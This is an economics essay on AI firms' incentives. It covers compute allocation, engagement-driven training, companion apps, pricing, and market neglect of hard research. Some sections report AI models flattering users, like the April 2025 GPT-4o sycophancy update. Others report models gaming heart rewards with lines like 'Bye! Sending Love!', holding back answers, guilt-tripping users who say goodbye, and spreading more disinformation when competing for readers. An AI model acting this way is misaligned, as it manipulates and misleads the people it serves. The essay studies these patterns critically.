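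If each clip earned 30 cents instead of five, video would return $3 per processor-hour, a profit of $1. The company should still move the processors to coding, which returns $10. It would run both only if it could buy more processor-hours at $2. A processor shortage can therefore lead a company to close a profitable entertainment product.

Coding wouldn't necessarily get all the processor-hours. If customers want only 700 hours of coding at the current price, and additional coding work would earn only $2.50 an hour, the remaining 300 hours should go to video at $3. The company has to compare what the next hour would earn in each use, because average hourly earnings can be misleading.

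There is good evidence that processors were scarce in 2026. Axios described a shortage at all the leading AI companies when Sora closed. In the third quarter Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term computing, which its prospectus says "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its long contracts. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the main reason its adjusted profit margin fell from 19% to 15%. A company would be unlikely to pay such prices unless it expected the extra computing to earn more than it cost, or feared losing customers without it.

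Companies don't follow the rule strictly, though. OpenAI serves more than a billion people who pay nothing, because some will subscribe later and others will look at ads. Training a new model earns nothing until the company releases it. The rule holds only if "return" includes money the company expects to earn later, and executives can disagree about how much that will be. In September 2025 OpenAI presumably expected Sora to earn much more than it did.

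Text-based entertainment may also do better than video by this measure. Role-play that uses five cents of computing an evening costs about $1.50 a month to run, so a customer who paid $10 a month would bring in nearly seven times that. If companion apps remain a small business, the reason is more likely to be a lack of paying customers than the price of processors. The leading companies have reason to be wary of this market, since OpenAI faces lawsuits from families who say that relatives harmed themselves after long conversations with ChatGPT.

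### What happens when AI gets cheaper

In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of running AI to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 4 September that year and GPT-6.1 Sol on 30 September. Sol matched Astra on a software engineering test at about a fifth of the cost per task.

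Cheaper computing could help video more than coding. An advertiser pays for a viewer's attention, which is just as valuable when the clip costs less to make. Coding companies compete on price, so customers may get most of the savings. In the invented example, suppose that a clip always earns five cents while the price of a coding task falls as fast as the computing it needs:

| | Now | Ten times less computing | A hundred times less computing |
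|---|---|---|---|
| Processor-hours per clip | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Return per processor-hour from video | $0.50 | $5 | $50 |
| Price of the coding task | $5.00 | $0.50 | $0.05 |
| Return per processor-hour from coding | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Processor-hours needed for 10 million clips | 1 million | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Video would start to cover its computing costs if the computing it needs fell fourfold, and it would earn as much per processor-hour as coding if that computing fell twentyfold. At a rate of 13-fold a year, these falls would take about six months and 14 months respectively. That rate is Epoch AI's estimate for benchmark scores, and the computing needed for video may fall more slowly.

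By the last column, the company would rather make a clip than do more coding, but the clips need very little of its computing power. People have limited time to watch, so entertainment could become very profitable and still leave nearly all the processors for other work. Entertainment would need many more processors if companies used the savings to make videos longer and sharper, or to generate a separate film for each viewer as she watches.

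Two of the assumptions may also favor video too much. If anyone can make a clip for almost nothing, far more clips will compete for the same viewers, and each may earn less than five cents. Businesses may also respond to lower prices by giving AI more work. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, but its total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. So far, demand for AI to do work has grown fast enough to use the processors freed up by lower costs.

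More than half of Sora's daily users left even though most of them were paying little or nothing for the videos, so a model that was cheaper to run would have reduced Sora's financial losses without bringing those users back.

### Does entertainment pay for other research?

In defending Sora, Altman implied that entertainment could help pay for scientific AI. But the app lost money. It also used processors that OpenAI wanted for other products and took time that researchers could have spent on other work.

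Some of that research may still be useful. The team moved to "world simulation", building models that predict how objects move and affect one another, to improve robots. A model that makes a convincing video of a glass falling off a table has to represent something about how glasses fall. But OpenAI has an obvious interest in presenting the move as useful for robotics, and a robot that works better because of Sora would be much stronger evidence than the company's description.

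Entertainment can also attract investors. Disney's promised $1 billion would have covered Sora's losses for more than two and a half years at $1 million a day. OpenAI as a whole makes no profit to spend on research and relies on investors to cover the gap, so a popular app could bring in more money from investors than from users. But Disney paid nothing, so this is evidence only of what entertainment might have contributed to OpenAI's research budget.

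The best evidence that money from attention can fund hard problems comes from Google. It bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and supported it through years of losses, including £477 million in 2019, when advertising supplied more than 80% of its parent company's revenue. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold system predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments, and the work later won a share of a Nobel Prize. Most of the advertising money came from search, so this example is better evidence that advertising can fund such work than that entertainment can. Gamers similarly helped to pay for the graphics chips that researchers later used, but Google's managers had to choose to spend the money on science.

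Managers can also choose to stop scientific work that their company can afford. Meta's scientists built their own protein-prediction system and used it to estimate the structures of more than 600 million proteins. In 2023 the company disbanded the team as it turned toward commercial AI, the Financial Times reported, although its advertising business was still earning billions of dollars in profit every quarter.

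## What leads a company to train AI to hold attention?

A company that earns more when people use its product more has a reason to train AI to hold attention. A company can also do this by accident, if it treats high ratings and return visits as proof that a model is helping people. Such training increases use and can make a model more flattering or less helpful. How much it harms users is far less certain.

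### How engagement enters a model

A chatbot's model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it learns to write answers that score well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI rates them using "reward signals" and updates the model to make responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

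Users rate very few answers, so companies train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would react to the rest. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this method at the companion app Chai. The researchers trained a reward model on records of whether people kept chatting after a reply. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and the share of users who came back rose by more than 30%.

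Meta has used engagement to train its chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators picked the more engaging of two replies, and Meta trained a reward model on their choices. Other models predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or send another message within ten minutes, and Meta used these predictions to choose training examples. It then tested new versions on randomly chosen users for seven days. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% on Meta's measure of breadth and 19.4% on its measure of depth.

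A simplified version of the score that training tries to raise is:

score = quality + *b* × engagement

Quality is the rating that annotators would give a reply. Engagement is the predicted chance that the user will react well or continue the conversation, and *b* is the weight the company puts on it. The formula leaves out the user's benefit because nobody can measure it during training, so the company has to hope that quality and engagement are good substitutes.

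Suppose someone asks how to fix a spreadsheet. One reply gives the whole answer. Another gives most of it and then hints at a trick that "few people know". The numbers are invented:

| Reply | Quality | Chance the user writes again | Score if *b* = 0.1 | Score if *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Most of the answer and a hint | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.87 | 1.01 |

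The user is better off with the whole answer. But once *b* is above 0.25, training teaches the model to hold something back.

Meta has tested on real users how much weight to give heart reactions when training a model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions, each trained with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. They differed in the weight on the predicted chance that a user would respond with a heart, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The versions with weights of 0.1 and 0.3 received 9.7% and 28% more hearts than the version with a weight of 0. Both scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began ending its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", which earned hearts without improving the replies.

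Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention, though a heart doesn't measure time spent. A new user whose share of hearted replies was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. People who already like a chatbot probably give more hearts and return more often, so the correlation doesn't show that hearts make people return.

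Each round of this training took 256 of Nvidia's H100 chips one to two days. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $12,000 to $25,000, not counting the original model or the staff. Training for engagement therefore takes very little computing power away from hard problems. It mainly changes how a model behaves, though serving the model also takes more computing power if people use it more.

A company can optimize for engagement without including it in the score used to train the model. If engineers build ten versions of a model and release the one that brings the most people back, they have selected for whatever brought those people back, good or bad.

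### How use can rise while benefit falls

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how even a company whose only aim is to make people happy could misjudge what they want. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have wanted more, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

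In their model, a user looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. Her impulses and her considered preferences can conflict, and the model treats the considered preferences as what she really wants. It has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item to her while she still wants to be there.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could do with the time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that she still wants more.
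- *p* is the chance that an item makes her look at another on impulse, whether or not she wants to.

On average she wants 1/(1 − *q*) items and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that she would rather leave, but impulse keeps her there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each of which costs her *W*. This gives:

average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

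If the net benefit would be negative, she doesn't visit at all. Suppose that *W* is 1, *v* is 1.3 and *q* is 0.9, and that the company makes its content steadily harder to stop looking at:

| *p* | Items she wants | Extra items on impulse | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| 0.80 | – | – | 0 | She stops visiting |

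As *p* rises to 0.75, her sessions become 30% longer and her benefit disappears. At 0.80 each visit would leave her worse off, so she quits. The company sees her engagement climb steadily, which looks like growing interest, until she suddenly leaves.

The company can't spot the problem from session length alone, because better content also makes sessions longer. If *p* stays at zero and *q* rises to about 0.917, the user also looks at 12 items, but her net benefit is 3.6 instead of 1.

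More compelling content can leave her better off, up to a point. Suppose *v* rises by 0.04 whenever *p* rises by 0.1, because the gripping items are also more enjoyable. Her benefit then grows from 3 to 4 as *p* goes from zero to 0.5. Beyond that point it falls, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.87.

Return visits are a better measure than session length, but they have a similar weakness. In the table, she keeps coming back while her benefit falls from 3 to almost nothing. Her visits show that the product is still better than nothing, not that the latest change helped her. The model also assumes that she can predict how a typical visit will turn out. Someone who always wrongly expects to stay for five minutes might return every day even though the visits leave her worse off.

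Kleinberg and colleagues had social media in mind. Chatbots differ because many conversations have a natural end, such as when the user's spreadsheet finally works. But a chatbot also writes each reply for one person, so it can end every reply with a question that person will want to answer.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised nearly everything they wrote. One asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this behaviour, known as sycophancy, as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

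OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer account on 2 May said the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

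Return visits also played a part in OpenAI's choice of a ChatGPT update, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had built many versions of the update and tested a handful on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that HH did too much to keep conversations going.

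The episode is strong evidence that ordinary ratings and product tests can favour flattery even when a company's own guidelines discourage it. There is no sign that OpenAI wanted a flattering model. But it changed several things at once and called its diagnosis an early assessment, so the thumbs-up signal may have been only a small part of the cause. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so most people may have liked the update as much as the testers did.

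Events later that year suggest that people did want a warm chatbot. In August OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and better at recognising users in distress, and some people complained that they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

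### Companion apps and long goodbyes

Some companion apps press people to stay when they try to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o pose as a user on six apps. In each of 200 chats per app, it exchanged four messages with a character and then said goodbye. The researchers counted the replies that used guilt, curiosity or other pressure to prolong the chat.

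| App | Replies that pressed the user to stay | Carried ads |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

Flourish is a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, and its score suggests that companies can avoid this behaviour. The audit doesn't show that the other five trained their models to do it. A model trained on thousands of romantic stories might produce a clingy goodbye even if the company never encouraged it. Chai, which had published a method for making conversations longer, had the lowest rate of the five.

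The researchers then tested whether the pressure works. They had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye, and they randomly varied its reply. After a polite farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. When the chatbot wrote that it wanted "to say one more thing" before they went, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. After pleas such as "I exist solely for you", they sent about 0.9 messages and stayed for 42 seconds.

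Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of people who wrote again after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. This is some of the clearest evidence that engagement can rise without people getting anything they value. But the effect was brief, and the researchers decided when everyone had to say goodbye, so some participants may have been happy to continue.

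Pressure can also drive customers away. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app, criticise it to others and see the company as legally liable. Needy and coercive messages had the strongest effects. A company that measured only session length would see that a user stayed an extra minute, but not that they cancelled their subscription a month later.

### Models that compete for an audience

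Competition for readers can make a model less truthful, though it doesn't always. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty readers with different personalities, who chose between pairs of posts. Training then made each model more likely to write the kind of post that won. In the version shown here, the models also learned to predict the readers' comments.

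| Model | Contests won against its untrained self | Posts with disinformation before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's summary gives a 188.6% increase in disinformation for Qwen, which is correct but amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's disinformation fell. One of Qwen's posts gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of at least 78. The share of posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour rose slightly, from 1.6% to 1.9% for Qwen and from 1.0% to 1.4% for Llama.

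El and Zou also trained models to write sales pitches and election messages, and every measure of bad behaviour rose in both tasks. Real people judged only some of the sales pitches, choosing the trained model's version in 56% of 925 comparisons. Nobody has shown that real readers would reward the false posts. Picking one post over another is also different from spending more time on an app, so the experiment is better evidence about competition for approval than about engagement.

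### Companions and well-being

The longest study of companion users found a very small link between heavy use and lower well-being. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots intensively at the start tended to be heavier users at follow-up, and heavier users had lower well-being. Through this indirect link, people who started one standard deviation above average in intensity (higher than about five in six people, if use follows a bell curve) scored only about 0.03 standard deviations lower on well-being. The study found no significant direct link between early use and later well-being.

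Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the link. But the same survey measured later chatbot use, time with others and later well-being, so loneliness or unhappiness may have led people to chatbots rather than the reverse. Nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't answer the second survey, and they may have fared better or worse than those who did.

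An earlier study by OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This study also doesn't establish that heavy use caused those outcomes, because people partly chose how much to use ChatGPT.

There is better evidence that a chatbot's manner can create demand for more companionship. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared versions of a chatbot that sought a relationship with the user to versions that avoided one. People who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions were about 5.8 percentage points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The effect was strongest at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, so a company trying to maximise attachment might not want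 the most affectionate chatbot possible.

### How the way of charging changes the incentive

Advertising gives a company the most direct reason to lengthen sessions, but other ways of charging also reward use. Suppose an hour of chat costs ten cents to run. With invented prices, the monthly profit from a light and a heavy user would be:

| Way of charging | 10 hours a month | 60 hours a month |
|---|---|---|
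| Ads that earn $0.25 an hour | $1.50 | $9 |
| Subscription at $20 a month | $19 | $14 |
| Charge of $0.30 an hour | $2 | $12 |
| Business licence at $30 a month | $29 | $24 |

With a flat subscription, heavy use reduces monthly profit. But if a light user cancels after five months and a heavy user stays for a year, the company earns $95 from the light user and $168 from the heavy one. It therefore wants people to return often enough to keep paying, ideally without using much computing power. OpenAI released its sycophantic update before ChatGPT carried any ads, so a company can end up with a model that flatters people into returning even without advertising.

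Charging for each use rewards a company for volume, as ads do, but the customer sees the bill. This tempts companies to make work longer than necessary, for example with wordy answers or an agent that checks the same file four times. Customers who notice can switch to a cheaper supplier.

The person who buys a chatbot for a business is usually not the one who uses it. A manager who buys licences for 500 employees wants finished work, and she pays for the time they spend talking to the chatbot. But she may decide whether to renew by checking how many employees use it, and they may like being flattered as much as anyone. Even a company that makes most of its money from businesses gains from being popular with personal users, because personal use can lead to business sales. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes people who first tried ChatGPT out of curiosity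 and then took it to work.

The evidence doesn't show how much pricing matters. Of the three companion apps with ads, two had the highest rates of manipulative replies to users saying goodbye, and one had nearly the lowest. Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising, has published detailed accounts of training for engagement, but other companies may train for it without publishing their methods.

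### Policies, lawsuits and customers who want accurate work

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But OpenAI said that it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. This policy was loose enough to allow the October target for daily users. OpenAI made a more demanding promise after the sycophancy episode, when it committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even if users in tests liked the new version, though the company itself decides when that applies.

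Lawsuits make the worst outcomes expensive for AI companies. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, including one from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide before he died. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases don't show how often the chatbot was the cause, but they give a company good reason to look for users in danger. Lawsuits give companies much less reason to reduce ordinary overuse, because people don't sue over harms as small as an hour of lost sleep.

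Laws on companion chatbots have also focused on the most serious risks. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 required companies to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they weren't talking to a person. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, also required a procedure for suicidal thoughts. It added break reminders every three hours for users known to be minors and let people sue over violations that injured them. An earlier draft would have restricted features that encourage people to use a chatbot more, but legislators removed that restriction. Neither law, when it took effect, stopped a company from training a model to hold an adult's attention.

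Customers who need accurate work may restrain companies more than these laws do. If a coding model flatters a programmer by saying her broken program works, she finds out when she runs it. OpenAI and Anthropic both depend heavily on business customers, so they would lose a lot by selling a model that tells people what they want to hear.

Romero argues that sycophancy annoys people who use ChatGPT for serious work but suits the larger number who want entertainment or companionship. If both groups use the same model, the serious users may protect the others from sycophancy. That protection weakens if a company can give each group something different. OpenAI already lets people choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly".

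### Enjoyment and use as evidence of value

People who spend an evening with an amusing chatbot may be having a good time, which is a benefit even if it produces nothing else. Use is also some evidence of value, because people usually stop using products they find useless.

Meta's results partly support this view. Nie and colleagues report that as engagement with its characters rose, the share of instructions the characters followed rose from 59% to 85%. People may have talked to the characters more because the characters got better at playing their parts. Han and colleagues also found that replies likely to earn hearts were generally more helpful, but hearts and helpfulness no longer went together when training put extra weight on hearts.

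Users describe benefits that a productivity measure would miss. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 people who used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week and interviewed 30 heavy users. Participants liked that the chatbots were always available and never lost patience. Some used Replika for help with writing and ChatGPT as a confidant, so an app's label is a poor guide to what people get from it. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22,374 online discussions about Character.AI and found that people used its characters to try out social roles and express emotions. Some also wrote about attachment and embarrassment. Participants in both studies were mostly enthusiasts, and people who had tried a companion and found it pointless were less likely to take part.

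How well usage reflects an app's value to people depends on why they use it. Someone who opens an app after dinner to continue a story has probably decided that it is worth her time. If she stays another ten minutes because a character begged her not to go, those minutes are weak evidence of what she wants. A company could learn more by asking people the next day whether they were glad they had stayed, or by letting them set a time limit and seeing how many did.

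Long-term use and satisfaction are slow to measure, which helps explain why companies rely on quicker measures. Chai could usually measure conversation length in about twelve hours, but to measure whether people were still using the app after 30 days, it had to keep them on the same chatbot for the whole month. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A company that does so has to wait longer to learn whether each update was an improvement, while its competitors can release a new version whenever ratings go up.

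## Does the market pay too little for work on hard problems?

Markets often pay too little for solutions that would help many people. Whoever finds one may collect only a small part of the benefit, and may have to wait fifteen years for it. But in 2026 AI companies solved several famous problems that almost nobody was offering to pay for. The work cost them little and brought prestige, and a computer could check the answers. Curing a disease is different because testing a drug on patients is slow and expensive however good the AI is.

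### Two meanings of "hard"

People call a problem hard when it takes great skill to solve. They also use the word for problems that matter a lot but that nobody will pay to solve. A problem can be hard in one sense and not the other:

| | Well paid | Poorly paid |
|---|---|---|
| Technically difficult | Rewriting a bank's software | A malaria vaccine |
| Technically easier | Giving a chatbot a new personality | Testing an old, cheap drug on a different disease |

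Programming is difficult, but companies pay well for it, so the AI industry's large income from coding is weak evidence about whether markets neglect anything. The examples in the right-hand column are a better test. Most people with malaria have little money to spend on a vaccine. Testing an old drug can be fairly routine, but a company that paid for the trial would have trouble recovering the cost, because any manufacturer can sell the drug once its patent has expired.

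### How market size affects invention

Firms invent more for bigger markets, and the best-known evidence comes from drugs. A good new drug enlarges its own market, so high sales could be a result of invention as well as a cause. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Linn therefore used the ageing of America's baby boomers, which has nothing to do with progress in chemistry. They worked out how much people of each age used each category of drug, then calculated how changes in population and income would have changed the market if those habits had stayed the same.

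When this potential market grew by 1%, about 4% more new non-generic drugs entered the US market. Actual sales also seemed to rise by about 4% for each 1% rise in the potential market, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to sales.

Acemoglu and Linn's model also shows how a disease can end up with no research at all. It can be written as:

*n* = *δπ* − *r*

Here *n* is the number of new drugs a year for a disease, *δ* is the average number of new drugs per dollar of research, *π* is the yearly profit from owning the best drug, and *r* is the interest rate. If the right side is negative, *n* is zero. The profit depends on the patients' total income.

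Suppose that $1 billion of research yields 0.2 new drugs on average and the interest rate is 5%. If the best drug makes $1 billion a year in profit, firms bring out a new drug every six or seven years on average. If patients have half as much money, the profit halves and a new drug comes out only every 20 years. If they have a quarter as much, research stops, even if the disease kills many people.

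Other studies have found a weaker response. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, by Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues, estimates that a 1% larger market brings only about 0.25% more new chemical entities, which are drugs with a new active ingredient. *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, by Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, examines an earlier stage, biomedical research. It finds that the larger market created by Medicare Part D, which began paying for older Americans' prescriptions in 2006, had no effect on such research over the next ten years.

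Demand probably influences firms choosing their next product more than it influences the scientists whose discoveries make those products possible. A big market for AI entertainment should bring more entertainment products, but it is less likely to change what university scientists study.

### How little inventors collect

The economist William Nordhaus calculated that innovators collect only about 2.2% of the total benefit from their innovations, a figure quoted in ITIF's *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation*. He measured how much of the productivity growth in American business from 1948 to 2001 became extra profit. Most of the gain went to customers through lower prices.

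Low appropriability favours entertainment only because inventors can capture a larger share of the value from some projects than from others. If every inventor collected 2.2% of the value they created, there would be too little invention of every kind, but the most valuable projects would still pay best. In practice, an app's owner can charge each user and lock out anyone who doesn't pay, while someone who discovers that hospitals can prevent infections by rearranging their wards can't easily charge the hospitals that copy the idea.

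Delay and the risk of failure matter too. A simple formula for what a project is worth to a company today is:

value to the company = *paB*/(1 + *i*)^*T* − *C*

*B* is the total benefit if the project works, *p* is the chance that it works, *a* is the share the company collects, *T* is the number of years until the benefit arrives, *i* is the yearly return that investors want, and *C* is the cost. For the value to society, *a* is 1, because it doesn't matter who gets the benefit. With invented numbers and a return of 10%:

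| | Entertainment app | Way to prevent a disease |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100 million | $100 million |
| Chance that it works | 50% | 20% |
| Total benefit if it works | $600 million | $10 billion |
| Years until the benefit arrives | 1 | 10 |
| Share the company collects | 40% | 10% |
| Value to the company | +$9 million | −$23 million |
| Value to society | +$173 million | +$671 million |

Preventing the disease is worth nearly four times as much to society as the app, but the company would build the app. This comparison includes the value of entertainment, since the app provides $600 million of benefit if it works.

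The result is also fairly easy to reverse, since either of two changes would make prevention the better investment. If the company could collect 15% of the benefit from prevention instead of 10%, the project would be worth $16 million to it. If the benefit arrived after five years instead of ten, the project would be worth $24 million.

### Research that pays late

Cancer research is useful for studying the effect of delay because the length of a trial depends heavily on how long the patients live. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) compare two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A private firm paid for a three-year trial of a treatment for patients whose cancer had spread. The US National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial of a treatment for early-stage patients, most of whom live for many years.

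American patents last 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file them before trials begin. If the trial were the only delay, a three-year trial would leave the company 17 years of protected sales, and an 18-year trial would leave it two. Managers who care too much about quick profits would make companies even less willing to run long trials.

Budish and colleagues counted the cancer trials in a large registry from 1973 to 2011. Some trials accepted patients at several stages, so these groups overlap:

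| Stage of cancer | Trials |
|---|---|
| Recurrent (has come back after treatment) | 17,679 |
| Metastatic (has spread to distant organs) | 11,923 |
| Regional (has spread nearby) | 10,404 |
| Localized (has not spread) | 6,083 |
| In situ (abnormal cells that have not invaded other tissue) | 152 |
| Prevention | 523 |

The table alone doesn't show that anything is wrong, because early cancers might offer fewer promising ideas, and society also prefers research that brings benefits sooner. The researchers therefore looked at cancers for which regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, an earlier sign such as a blood test, in place of survival. For those cancers, longer survival wasn't associated with fewer trials, so a shortage of ideas probably isn't the main explanation. They also found that as survival time increased, the number of privately funded trials fell more steeply than the number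 of publicly funded ones. This suggests a problem with private incentives, since public funders presumably faced the same science.

"Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?" estimates that American cancer patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of these delays, worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year. That estimate is less certain than the evidence that delay discourages research, because it depends on a guess about how much the missing trials would have helped patients.

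An AI company can release a new chatbot feature or coding tool within weeks and see the revenue within months. Impatience for returns therefore shifts money away from slow medical research, but the money may go to coding tools rather than entertainment.

### When the market favours the wrong technology

Society can spend enough on research overall and still fund the wrong research. In the 2010s, Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics and more than $30 billion a year on dietary supplements, although there is little good evidence that supplements work. The comparison comes from *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023), which examines how far the market's choice of technologies is from the best one.

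Acemoglu's model has two competing technologies, such as preventing a disease and treating people who already have it. Firms put too much research into one if it has higher profit margins or causes harm they don't pay for. Past research can also make further research in the same area easier, so a small bias can grow.

For health care, he estimated margins from the accounts of listed companies. Firms that mainly treat illness charged about 170% more than their costs, compared with 46% for firms that mainly prevent or detect it. With these margins, the model implies that the best ratio of treatment technology to prevention technology is less than half the ratio the market produces. The loss equals about 5% or 6% of health care consumption. A second method, which compared how much healthy life each of 71 medical technologies provided per dollar, gave a loss of 17% to 18%.

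The gap between those results shows how uncertain the size of the loss is, and Acemoglu calls his numbers suggestive. Company accounts are a poor guide to margins on individual products, and he had to use articles on 279 diseases, not sorted into prevention and treatment, to estimate how medical research responds to incentives. In those data, a 1% higher burden from a disease in a country was associated with 0.11% to 0.14% more research on it, so research follows need quite weakly.

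The same method gives a loss of about 1% of consumption for factory automation and 2% to 3% for energy. Acemoglu made no estimate for entertainment. AI entertainment would attract too much research if it had unusually high margins or did a lot of uncounted harm, but so far companies have earned higher margins on some kinds of work than on entertainment.

### Problems that AI solved without a buyer

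AI companies would not have spent 2026 proving theorems if they worked only on what customers would pay for. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of that year was about $7.7 million an hour, more than seven times the prize.

In September, OpenAI released a solution to another of Clay's million-dollar problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids flow. According to the newsletter in which Williams reported the Riemann proof, OpenAI spent millions on the Navier–Stokes solution, so the prize can't have been the reason for the work. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger result.

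OpenAI also settled how quickly a computer can multiply two large matrices, or tables of numbers. The method taught in school takes about *n*³ steps for matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *n*^2.81 steps, and by 2024 researchers had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October, then proved in November that no method can do better. Doubling *n* multiplies the work by eight with the school method, but by only about 4.8 with the best possible one.

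Maier explains that the result won't change practical computing, because it describes how the number of steps needed to multiply matrices grows as the matrices become extremely large. So the discovery is less valuable to a company with a huge computing bill than it might sound, even though AI systems spend most of their time multiplying matrices.

OpenAI did not notice that its model had solved a problem open since the 1970s until two outside mathematicians pointed it out, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*. The model solved it while proving the matrix result, which first required proving something about the work needed to check whether every item in a list is different.

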